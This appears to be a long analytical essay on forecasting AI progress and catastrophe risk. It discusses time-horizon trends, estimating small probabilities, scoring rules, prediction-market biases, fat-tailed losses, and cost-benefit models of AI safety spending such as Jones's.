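GPT-5 also disappointed people who had been following the *AI 2027* scenario. In the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one commenter noted that the scenario's curve implied an 80 percent horizon of about four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, up from a previous best of 20, and the commenter doubted that any model would reach eight times that length that year. None did, since the best was still 1.5 hours the following April. But anyone who thought GPT-5 marked the start of a plateau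 was also wrong, because by May 2026 the record was more than seven times GPT-5's.

*METR time horizons now 10x/year* forecast that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027 because of the limits on reinforcement learning. That slowdown has not arrived yet. The doubling time reported in November was 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year.

The predicted slowdowns have not come, but there are few such predictions to judge by. Most are individual statements without probabilities, and none has been scored systematically, as the tournament's questions were. They also concern different things, so a person can be right that pre-training is yielding less but wrong about AI progress, or right that *AI 2027* was too fast but wrong to expect a stall.

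### Why past accuracy is a poor guide to a plateau

Trend extrapolation was at least as accurate as the experts in the 2022 tournament, and a forecaster who extended the recent trend in METR's time-horizon measure would have done well. But this method fails in the year a trend breaks, and that year matters most to a firm with a loan.

Past success also does little to show how likely a break is. Suppose that a plateau has the same chance of starting in any year. If the chance is 5 percent, four years in a row without one will occur 81 percent of the time. If it is 20 percent, they will still occur 41 percent of the time. The four years since the tournament closed therefore favour the lower figure by only about two to one. Over the next five years, the lower figure implies a 23 percent chance of a plateau and the higher one 67 percent. A lender would treat those as very different loans. (The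 annual chances are invented, and knowledge of chips, power and finance should narrow the range more than counting years can.)

The shape of the curve does not help much either. METR says it does not fit an S-shaped curve to its data because the early part of one looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Suppose two such curves start at one hour and initially double at the same rate, but one levels off at 100 hours and the other at 10,000. When a pure exponential would have reached 40 hours, the first curve is at 29 and the second is at almost 40. METR's 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so a single measurement with that much uncertainty could not tell the two apart. Yet the first curve has less than two doublings left, while the second has eight.

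Climate technology shows that experts don't always underestimate technology. Adjusting all their forecasts upwards in 2022 would have improved those for AI but worsened those for hydrogen and carbon capture, which were already too optimistic. The climate forecasts were wrong about the cost and quantity of things that companies had to finance and build, while the AI forecasts were wrong about test scores.

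By that standard, forecasts of data-centre construction may be more like those on the climate questions. The median LEAP expert expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, in line with projections by the International Energy Agency. Limits on grid connections and finance could slow that growth even if models kept improving. But AI companies' revenue is also measured in money rather than test scores, and forecasters put it at about half the actual figure. Because the errors have been this large in both directions, the firm can't reliably correct an expert's forecast, and it would do better to check whether it could survive a large error in either direction.

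## Estimating a small probability and the size of the loss

When an expert puts the chance of a plateau at 10 percent, the firm cannot tell which event she had in mind, what she compared it with or how much she trusts her own reasoning. If she works out the figure in steps, others can check each step. The same steps apply to the government's question about acceleration, where the probability may be smaller and the loss has no obvious upper limit.

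### From a question to a first estimate

The event needs a definition and a date, so that two people who disagree today will agree later on whether it happened. The firm might ask whether the top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index will rise by less than five points, the size of the jump in November 2026, between the start of 2028 and the end of 2029. Anyone could settle that question, but the firm cares more about whether the rent on its chips will fall below its loan payments for two quarters in a row. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call this a trade-off between rigour and relevance, and they recommend asking several questions whose weaknesses offset each other.

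A precise question can measure something very different from what people care about. More than 1,300 forecasters on the site Metaculus together gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, agree with the figure but think it means little, because the question defines parity by results on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

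The forecaster then looks for a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to suggest how often such an event happens. This is easy for car accidents, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that an insurer's estimate might vary by 20 percent depending on the data it used. Finding a reference class is harder for one-off events. When Greece looked likely to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have compared a Greek exit with failed negotiations, countries leaving international agreements or forced currency conversions.

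People cite aircraft speeds and antibiotics because they stalled, so these examples cannot show how often technologies stall. The firm needs a list that also includes technologies that kept improving. Suppose, with invented figures, that 4 out of 20 technologies stalled within five years after a decade of exponential growth, but only 1 out of 8 in computing. That gives a starting range of about 12 to 20 percent. Supporting a very low estimate takes far more cases. If an event has not happened in n independent cases, the data rule out only probabilities above about 3/n (at the usual 95 percent confidence level), so a figure below 1 percent requires about 300 cases without the event.

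Splitting the event by cause gives a second estimate to compare with the first. Suppose a technical limit, a loss of finance and a legal halt each have a 5 percent chance of causing a plateau by the chosen date. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. If they always occur together, it is 5 percent. The actual chance is probably in between, since disappointing models would scare off investors. Correlation makes a plateau less likely but more damaging, because the firm would face weak demand and nervous lenders at the same time.

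People tend to give the parts of an event more total probability than the whole. Karger and colleagues warn forecasters about this error, in which someone's probabilities for a war in each region add up to more than her probability for a war anywhere. It helps to estimate the whole event separately and then reconcile the two. An incomplete list makes the total too low, as when the firm lists ways that progress could stall and misses one. If the list is of ways humanity could survive advanced AI, the same omission makes the estimate of the danger too high. *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025) raises this objection to one such list.

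Acceleration is easier to split into a sequence. AI must first automate most AI research, the research must then speed up despite limited compute, and the result must overwhelm the government's ability to respond. The forecaster estimates the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the estimates together. With invented figures of 50, 20 and 10 percent, the product is 1 percent. Each estimate may be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, and Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that averages are then misleading. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6 percent, but he prefers to show the full range of possible values. For a single decision, though, the average is the right number. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 10 percent, the chance of the event is 5.05 percent. The range is still worth reporting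 because it shows how much the government could gain from finding out which figure is right.

Several people should go through these steps separately before comparing answers. Taking the median of their answers usually helps, as it did in the 2022 tournament and in Metaculus' *Analysis of 20,000 predictions*. But with small probabilities, the method of combining answers can matter more than the answers themselves. Suppose five judges say 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 20 percent. The median is 0.5 percent, while the mean is 4.5 percent, almost entirely because of the judge who said 20. There is no formula for choosing between them, so the others should ask her what she knows. The mean is closer to the truth if she has seen a danger that they missed, and the median is closer if she has misread the question.

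Many people have little intuition for the difference between a 1 percent chance and a 0.01 percent chance. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends comparing probability judgments with coin flips or dice rolls, and discusses stating them as ranges. A 1 percent chance lies between the chances of flipping six and seven heads in a row, while a 0.01 percent chance is slightly less likely than thirteen heads in a row.

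### When the argument itself may be wrong

An estimate built this way is the probability of the event if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it is not. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if it is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

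The correction is also large at the probabilities that come up in AI policy. Suppose an analyst argues that the risk of a runaway acceleration is 1 in 10,000. If the argument has a 5 percent chance of being flawed, and the risk is 5 percent if it is flawed, the total risk is 0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.26 percent. This is about 26 times the original figure, and 96 percent of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

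Ord and colleagues judge how likely an argument is to be flawed by considering its background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. If these have a 99, 97 and 99 percent chance of being good enough, there is a 95 percent chance that all three are. Simple errors are common even in careful work. Studies of hospital drug charts imply that about 1 to 2 percent of doses were wrong, and a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in roughly 11 percent of statistical results. Nobody has a theory of AI progress as reliable as the physics behind an asteroid forecast, so most arguments about AI probably have more than a 5 percent chance of error.

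According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10^(−40) that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole. The chance that physicists have overlooked something is far larger, so the number is mostly an estimate of how safe the collider is if they have overlooked nothing.

Doubt about the argument pushes an estimate of 1 in 10,000 up because there is almost no room for the true risk to be lower. For the same reason, someone who is 99 percent sure of an acceleration should lower her figure. A serious difficulty is that the total depends on the risk that remains if the argument fails, which is usually a guess. If that risk is 0.1 percent instead of 5 percent, the total falls from 0.26 percent to less than 0.015 percent. A second argument that reaches the same conclusion by a different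 route helps more than refining the first. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 400, and the total drops to about 0.02 percent. Two arguments that rely on the same scaling trend would lower the total much less.

### Why track records say little about rare events

Past accuracy gives little help in choosing between forecasters of rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 100 independent events, another gives 3 percent, and none of the events happens. The probability of that result is 0.99^100, or 37 percent, if the first is right and 0.97^100, or 4.8 percent, if the second is. The evidence therefore favours the first forecaster by about 8 to 1. If one event had happened, the ratio would be only 2.5 to 1, and if two had happened, the evidence would slightly favour the second forecaster. Few people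 have made 100 comparable forecasts about AI, and the events they forecast would not be independent.

Scoring rules also give little weight to large relative errors in small probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². Forecasting 1 percent when the true probability is 3 percent therefore adds only 0.0004 to the expected score. Forecasting 40 percent when the true probability is 60 percent adds 0.04, a hundred times as much. Yet a government that prepares for a 1 percent risk when it faces a 3 percent risk has underestimated its expected loss by two-thirds.

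Karger and colleagues favour a logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is more sensitive to errors near zero, and anyone who calls an event impossible receives an infinite penalty if it occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor think even this is not enough. They imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, one of whom never forecasts below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before we could be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster had the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, each would have to make about a trillion.

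Those figures depend on a test that is badly designed for telling the forecasters apart. They answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred is about an event rare enough to reveal the difference between them. If both answered the same questions, all with true probabilities below 1 percent, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. Weather forecasters could run such a test, but it isn't feasible for AI catastrophes, so the practical conclusion still holds even though the trillion figure overstates the problem.

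Another approach, reciprocal scoring, rewards a team for predicting the median forecast of another skilled team. Karger and colleagues like it because the teams get feedback within days, even on questions about 2050. However, it measures agreement, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that teams may copy the last published median when evidence is scarce.

### Whether people overestimate rare events

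The evidence on whether people overestimate rare events is mixed, partly because it comes from different settings. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites a study of more than 20,000 horse races in which bettors overestimated the chances of outsiders and undervalued favourites, a pattern economists call the favourite–longshot bias. But *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) notes that researchers have found the reverse in betting on American baseball and ice hockey.

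Prediction markets provide far more data. On Polymarket, traders buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 5 cents looks like a 5 percent chance. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) covers 588 million trades. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19 cents per dollar spent, with a margin of error from a loss of 47 cents to a gain of 8. The result was a loss of 6 percent when every contract counted equally, but a gain of 4 percent when the researchers first grouped related contracts by event. Longshots on politics and cryptocurrency lost money under both of the study's main methods, while those on sport did not.

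The errors in probability were small. The pooled figures imply that the average longshot cost about 1.2 cents and paid out slightly less than 1 percent of the time. Market prices can therefore be close to the actual probabilities of unlikely events when the market covers hundreds of thousands of questions that resolve quickly.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, finds that prediction-market prices are less reliable when the event is far off. He analysed 353 million trades on Polymarket and Kalshi to estimate how often events at a given price actually happen. By his estimate, a price of 10 cents in Kalshi's political markets more than a month from closing corresponds to a probability of about 2 percent. In weather markets within an hour of closing, the same price corresponds to about 18 percent. (Both conversions ignore a smaller correction for any general lean towards yes or no.) Questions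 about AI in 2030 look more like the distant political ones, which suggests that people may overestimate the chance of unlikely AI outcomes. But Le left out prices below 5 cents, so his results do not cover the probabilities that matter most for tail scenarios.

Officials seem to have the same tendency. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected more than 60,000 judgments from about 2,000 national security officials in over forty countries. The officials were heavily overconfident and too ready to believe false statements. In one test, half of a group estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance of the opposite. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) reports that the answers to such pairs consistently added up to more than 100 percent. A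 ministry can run the same simple check by asking one group for the chance of an acceleration and another for the chance of none. Two minutes of training improved the officials' judgments significantly.

Karger and colleagues note that people give tiny probabilities too much weight when a question draws attention to them and tend to ignore them otherwise. A minister who commissions a study of runaway AI may get an inflated figure for it and no figure for a danger that nobody asked about. People can also underestimate an event they have discussed for months, as the superforecasters did when they gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a mathematics gold medal by 2025.

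### The same probability with a different loss

Even a perfectly calibrated probability doesn't measure how bad the event would be. Taleb (2020), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who expected the market to rise but had bet on a fall. His boss thought this was a contradiction, but the trader believed that a fall, though less likely, could be very large.

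The gap between probability and expected loss is widest when losses are fat-tailed, meaning that rare extreme values account for much of the average. In a common model, the chance that a loss X exceeds a high threshold K is

P(X > K) ≈ L·K^(−α)

where L is a constant and a smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is greater than 1, the average loss in the cases above K is K·α/(α − 1). The table applies this to three invented risks.

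| Type of loss | Chance of losing $1 billion or more | Average loss when that happens | Expected loss from such events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always exactly $1 billion | 1% | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Moderate tail, α = 3 | 1% | $1.5 billion | $15 million |
| Fat tail, α = 1.1 | 1% | $11 billion | $110 million |

A forecaster who said 1 percent for all three risks would be equally accurate each time, but the last risk is eleven times as costly as the first. A small error in α can also change the average loss greatly, from $6 billion at α = 1.2 to $21 billion at α = 1.05. If α is 1 or below, the average is infinite, a problem that also arises in the economist Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem about climate policy.

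Taleb uses this to attack the finding that people overestimate rare risks. People who are asked about deaths from tornadoes or botulism may be thinking about how severe an outbreak could be as well as how likely it is. They can overestimate the probability and still underestimate the expected harm. He also argues that asking whether there will be a "collapse" has little meaning under fat tails, because there is no typical collapse.

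In 2022, Taleb and co-authors called research on superforecasters a "masquerade" that tried to assess extreme risks through sports-like tournaments. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that assessing extreme risks was never the aim. The American intelligence agencies that funded the original tournaments wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and the organisers chose events they thought were 10 to 90 percent likely. They concede that the benefits of training and selecting forecasters may shrink towards zero as events get rarer, though nobody had tested where that happens.

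Tetlock and colleagues respond to their critics by asking what policymakers should do instead. Society cannot prepare fully for every imaginable catastrophe, so it has to decide which ones are too implausible to act on. Whoever decides is using a probability, even if they never write it down. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if early warnings had raised his estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1 percent to 10 percent.

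Their own rough figures for forecasting skill show why rare events are so difficult. Superforecasters can catch half of the real threats while raising false alarms in 16 percent of harmless cases. To catch 99 percent of the threats, they must accept false alarms in 90 percent of harmless cases. If their skill carried over to threats that are real 1 percent of the time, catching half of the real threats in 10,000 cases would produce 50 correct alarms and about 1,580 false ones, so an alarm would be right 3 percent of the time. Taleb's point is that whether 3 percent is enough to act on depends on the size of the loss, but a government would also need to estimate the probability to decide.

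The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests about what a planner needs. She needs both the probability that losses will exceed some threshold and the distribution of losses beyond it. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) explain that she must also check the two separately, because no proper scoring rule (one that rewards honest forecasts) can reliably distinguish a correct distribution from one with the wrong tail. They test whether extremes occur as often as predicted, and then whether the sizes of those extremes match the forecast. They use European rainfall, which has a long record, but there is almost no AI data for the second test.

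The firm's problem is easier because the most it can lose in a plateau is everything it owns. It therefore mainly needs a good estimate of the probability that it will miss its loan payments. A government's possible loss from a fast acceleration has no such limit, so two officials who agree on the probability could still disagree widely about the expected loss.

### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

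In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make the most direct case against using probabilities of human extinction from AI in public policy. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, reasoning from a reliable theory or relying on personal judgment. Extinction by AI has no close precedent, and no theory of it compares to the physics that lets astronomers infer the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones. That leaves judgment, and judgments in the 2022 tournament varied widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it below 0.12 percent.

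They also expect the estimates to be too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic score heavily penalizes a forecast near zero if the event occurs, which gives an uncertain forecaster a reason to choose the upper part of her range. The authors accept that there are also reasons to expect underestimates, but find them less persuasive.

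Narayanan and Kapoor's statistical argument rests on one about legitimacy. A state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, they argue, and a forecaster's feeling that the risk is 10 percent is a weak reason. They therefore don't object to companies using such forecasts, or to governments using forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. They want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the extinction risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

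A reader replied below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that a sensible policy should also work if the risk is high. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough numbers because doing nothing is also a choice. It compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large trials to support them when they warned against the launch in 1986. The comparison is imperfect because engineers understood rockets far better than anyone understands a hypothetical superintelligence, but it shows that officials often have to act on contested estimates.

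Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a measure would change the risk. Better forecasting alone would not solve this problem, because a single figure for the risk does not show what the forecaster assumed about policy. If a forecaster says 2 percent because she expects strict laws, a minister who takes the figure as proof that the laws are unnecessary has misunderstood it. Forecasters can estimate the danger from an asteroid as if nobody intervened, but AI has no such baseline because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of selling them. The best available remedy is to ask for two forecasts, one with the measure and one without, though both will still be judgments.

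The essay argues convincingly that nobody can use track records to choose between a 0.4 percent and a 3 percent risk of extinction. This is a less convincing reason to do without numbers, because somebody has to say what the range is before choosing a policy that suits "a range of possible estimates". The justification a government needs also depends on the policy. A weaker one may be enough for keeping emergency powers in reserve, which restricts people far less than stopping a training run. The authors think forecasters can usefully answer questions about AI's abilities, and whether AI progress will double in speed by 2028 is one of those questions.

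### Estimating what is at stake

The best recent evidence on the economic stakes comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the American economy. Without assuming a particular scenario, the median member of every group expected annual growth of 2.5 percent, somewhat above the usual official forecasts. The researchers then asked what would happen under "rapid progress", a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

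In that scenario, the economists expected growth of 3.5 percent a year, and the experts as a whole about 4 percent. They expected the share of adults who work or are looking for work to fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. About half of that fall, or some 10 million jobs, would be due to AI, and much of the rest to an ageing population. The economists also thought the richest tenth of households would own 80 percent of all wealth. An extra percentage point of growth for twenty years would make the economy about 21 percent larger, so on these figures rapid progress would bring a large total gain and heavy losses for some people. A plateau would mean forgoing much of that gain.

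These are central estimates, and a planner concerned with tail scenarios also needs to know how bad things could get. The economists' answers spread out much more when they assumed rapid progress. The models that the survey reviews differ even more. In one, AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while in another, productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year as wages collapse, unless governments redistribute income. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long run concerned what very capable AI would do to the economy, not how soon it would arrive. A government could therefore settle on a probability of rapid progress and still have most of this disagreement left to resolve. The survey was also about growth, work and wealth, so it is a poor guide to the damage from a major cyberattack or an engineered pandemic.

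*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes a way to quantify such disasters. One team would write detailed accounts of catastrophes that have not happened. Insurance underwriters, working independently, would estimate how likely each is and what it would cost. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the teams would repeat the exercise as they learned more. The method is meant to counter what the paper calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of judging future risks only by past experience.

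They take their model from American terrorism insurance. In 2024 a federal programme asked insurers to imagine a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT, a stated quantity of radioactive caesium and a light wind from the southwest. Insurers had to estimate the damage to property, the lost business and the claims from workers in the area. That detail lets an insurer look up which buildings it covers. An underwriter cannot price a risk described only as "catastrophic misuse", so a comparable AI scenario would have to specify which systems fail, for how long and who depends on them.

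The simplest version of their mathematics treats disasters as random arrivals, each with a random cost:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

If disasters occur independently at an average rate of r a year, and the average loss from each is m, the expected loss over t years is r·m·t. Suppose, with invented figures, that r is 0.02 and m is $50 billion. The expected loss over ten years is then $10 billion, but there is an 82 percent chance that no disaster occurs in that time, so an agency that prepared for one would probably look wasteful.

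The terrorism exercise is a better precedent for estimating losses than for estimating probabilities, because the insurers asked about Atlanta were told to assume that the bomb had gone off. Underwriters know what it costs when a factory closes for a month, but they have no special knowledge of how often AI might close one. Detail could even make their probability estimates worse, since a vivid story can seem more likely than a vague one although every added detail makes it less likely. Carpenter and colleagues hope instead that writing out an implausible story will expose its weak points and lower the estimate. Friedman's test with reversed questions would be an easy way to find out which effect is stronger. The underwriters would also have to avoid counting overlapping stories twice and allow for disasters that nobody has imagined.

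## Weighing the cost of action against the risk

Once the government has a probability and a loss, it can compare the cost of a precaution with what the precaution would save on average. Let p be the probability of the disaster, L the loss if it happens, e the share of that loss a measure would prevent, and C the measure's cost. The measure saves p·e·L on average, so it is worth taking when p·e·L is greater than C, or

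p > C/(e·L)

The break-even probability of a programme is its cost divided by the loss it would prevent if the disaster happened. Suppose, with invented figures, that a $10 billion programme to protect hospitals and power grids would prevent 20 percent of a $2 trillion loss from an AI-run cyberattack. It would save $400 billion if the attack came, so it breaks even at 10/400, or 2.5 percent. An official who puts the chance of an attack at 4 percent and one who puts it at 30 percent can both support the programme without settling their disagreement.

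The firm can use the same rule to decide whether to protect itself against a plateau. If a plateau would cost it $8 billion, and a $300 million contract clause would let it cancel chip orders and avoid half of that loss, the clause is worth buying when the probability of a plateau is above 7.5 percent. The rule is based only on the average outcome, so a firm that a plateau would bankrupt could reasonably pay more. Many philosophers also reject this kind of reasoning when the probabilities are very small.

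The rule helps decide whether a given measure is worth buying, but not how large the budget should be. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a result that Gordon and Loeb proved for computer security in 2002. Under broad assumptions about how spending reduces risk, the best budget never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss. In a simple case, where spending x leaves a fraction exp(−ax) of an expected loss D, the sum of the spending and the remaining loss is smallest at x = ln(aD)/a. This budget is a fraction ln(aD)/(aD) of the expected loss, which peaks at 1/e, or about 37 percent. If aD is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, so the best budget is zero.

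### Jones's model of spending on AI safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this kind of reasoning to human extinction, starting from the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, they would pay $10 million in total to save one life on average. American agencies use about that figure when they write safety rules. It implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, that comes to roughly 5 percent of GDP a year, counting only people alive today. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent.

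The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, which no budget can promise to do. Jones therefore needs a function that links spending to risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·exp(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk of extinction if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α sets how quickly spending x removes that share. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent and φ is one half. Spending one year's GDP removes half of the removable risk, so the total risk falls to 0.75 percent. Spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625 percent, and no amount of spending lowers it below 0.5 percent.

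People with income y then choose x to maximise u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))·β·V, where u is the wellbeing they get from consumption, V is the value of the rest of their lives and β discounts it for the wait. The best choice satisfies

u′(y − x) = −δ′(x)·β·V

The left side is the wellbeing they lose by giving up one more dollar of consumption, and the right side is the value of the extra chance of survival that dollar buys.

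With the baseline inputs, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. Because the inputs are uncertain, he also ran 10 million simulations, varying the initial risk from 0 to 2 percent and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, mainly those that combined a low risk with ineffective spending. One percent of American GDP is now more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026).

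### What a dollar of safety buys

Jones's baseline budget fails the break-even rule. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. That would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at the value of life Jones uses. Even the first $85,000 per person, equal to one year's GDP, would lower the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point, worth $25,000. The budget is also far above Gordon and Loeb's ceiling, even though the ceiling applies to the kind of function Jones uses.

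The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the rest of a person's life in years of consumption, but it counts only one year of the sacrifice, even though the spending lasts ten. Counting all ten years has the same effect on the best budget as dividing the risk by ten.

| Risk of extinction without spending | Best yearly budget in Jones's model | Best yearly budget, charging for all ten years |
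|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

With the correction, spending is worthwhile only above a risk of about 2.4 percent. Most of the simulated runs would then give a budget of zero, because none of them has a risk above 2 percent. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At this level of effectiveness, those figures would still support a very large budget, but a 1 percent risk would not.

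That level of effectiveness is the weakest input. Valuing 340 million American lives at $10 million each gives a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, and a 1 percent chance of it is an expected loss of $34 trillion. A $100 billion programme would therefore pay for itself if it removed 0.3 percent of the risk, lowering it from 1 percent to 0.997 percent. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls spending of $100 billion straightforward to justify. His baseline function implies that it would remove only about 0.1 percent of the risk. But he arrived at that function by imagining what spending a whole year's GDP might achieve, and the first $100 billion could go to the most promising projects. If those were three times as effective as the function implies, the spending would be justified.

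In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its compute among customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. He fits the model to the AI Futures Project's illustrative judgments, which include a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Moving compute from customers to safety research cuts that risk to 51 percent, and customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the dangerous period. If the risk starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. These relative reductions, about a third and two-fifths, are hundreds of times what Jones's function gives for $100 billion. But Gan and Jones both assumed how productive safety research would be. Nobody has measured its productivity in terms of the danger it removes, as Gan points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

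That gap also limits what a regulator can promise. In the second paper, a regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe without delaying development by more than a year, so that a rival cannot take the lead. Meeting the cap requires halving the danger almost six times. Even if the company uses all its compute for safety, each halving takes nearly three months at the assumed productivity. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both the risk cap and the one-year limit.

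In *Existential AI risk*, a discussion of Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) finds his main conclusion hard to dispute and does not raise the mismatch of units. Her doubts are about the dollar value placed on a life. The usual $10 million comes from dangers such as car crashes, where a country that pays for safety keeps most of the benefit. She suggests that defence against asteroids is a better comparison, because they could also kill people everywhere. By her rough estimate, $3 billion of American spending took 1.2 in 100,000 off the ten-year chance of a strike that would wipe out the population. That works out at about $750,000 per American life, a tenth of the figure Jones's approach implies over the same period.

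Low spending on asteroid defense does not prove that low spending is right. Chevalier notes that voters may want protection but be unable to judge small probabilities, and that each country has a reason to leave the cost to other countries. The second problem could be worse for AI, because if the United States slows its companies down, another country may speed up to take advantage.

A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) objects that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, about 2,000 times less than the $10 million. On Jones's function, spending $100 billion on AI safety would save about 90,000 lives worldwide on average, at more than $1 million each. The charities could not keep saving lives for $5,000 each if they received $100 billion, and the commenter accepts that concern for future generations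 strengthens the case for AI safety. But the objection holds for the next few million dollars of a fixed budget. A measure that passes a break-even test is better than spending nothing, but a cheaper measure may be better still.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions the assumption, made in models like Jones's, that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. These models don't account for the incentives it would have to harm or help them. A lower chance of harm would raise every break-even probability in proportion.

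### How the path of scaling changes the risk

The danger that safety spending has to reduce depends on how fast AI improves. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave these answers.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
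|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Suppose a government gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance and treats every other outcome as slow. If the risk by 2100 is 10 percent under rapid progress and 2 percent under slow progress, the total risk is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2, or 3.6 percent, and more than half of it comes from the rapid path. If rapid progress has only a 5 percent chance, the total is 2.4 percent, with about a fifth from the rapid path. Making rapid progress four times less likely therefore reduces the total risk by only a third.

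Rapid progress matters more over short periods. If it has a 20 percent chance of happening, the risk by 2030 is about 0.26 percent, and three-quarters of that risk comes from the rapid path. A government preparing emergency powers for the next few years has good reason to focus on rapid progress. An agency meant to last for decades would also need to address dangers that build up slowly.

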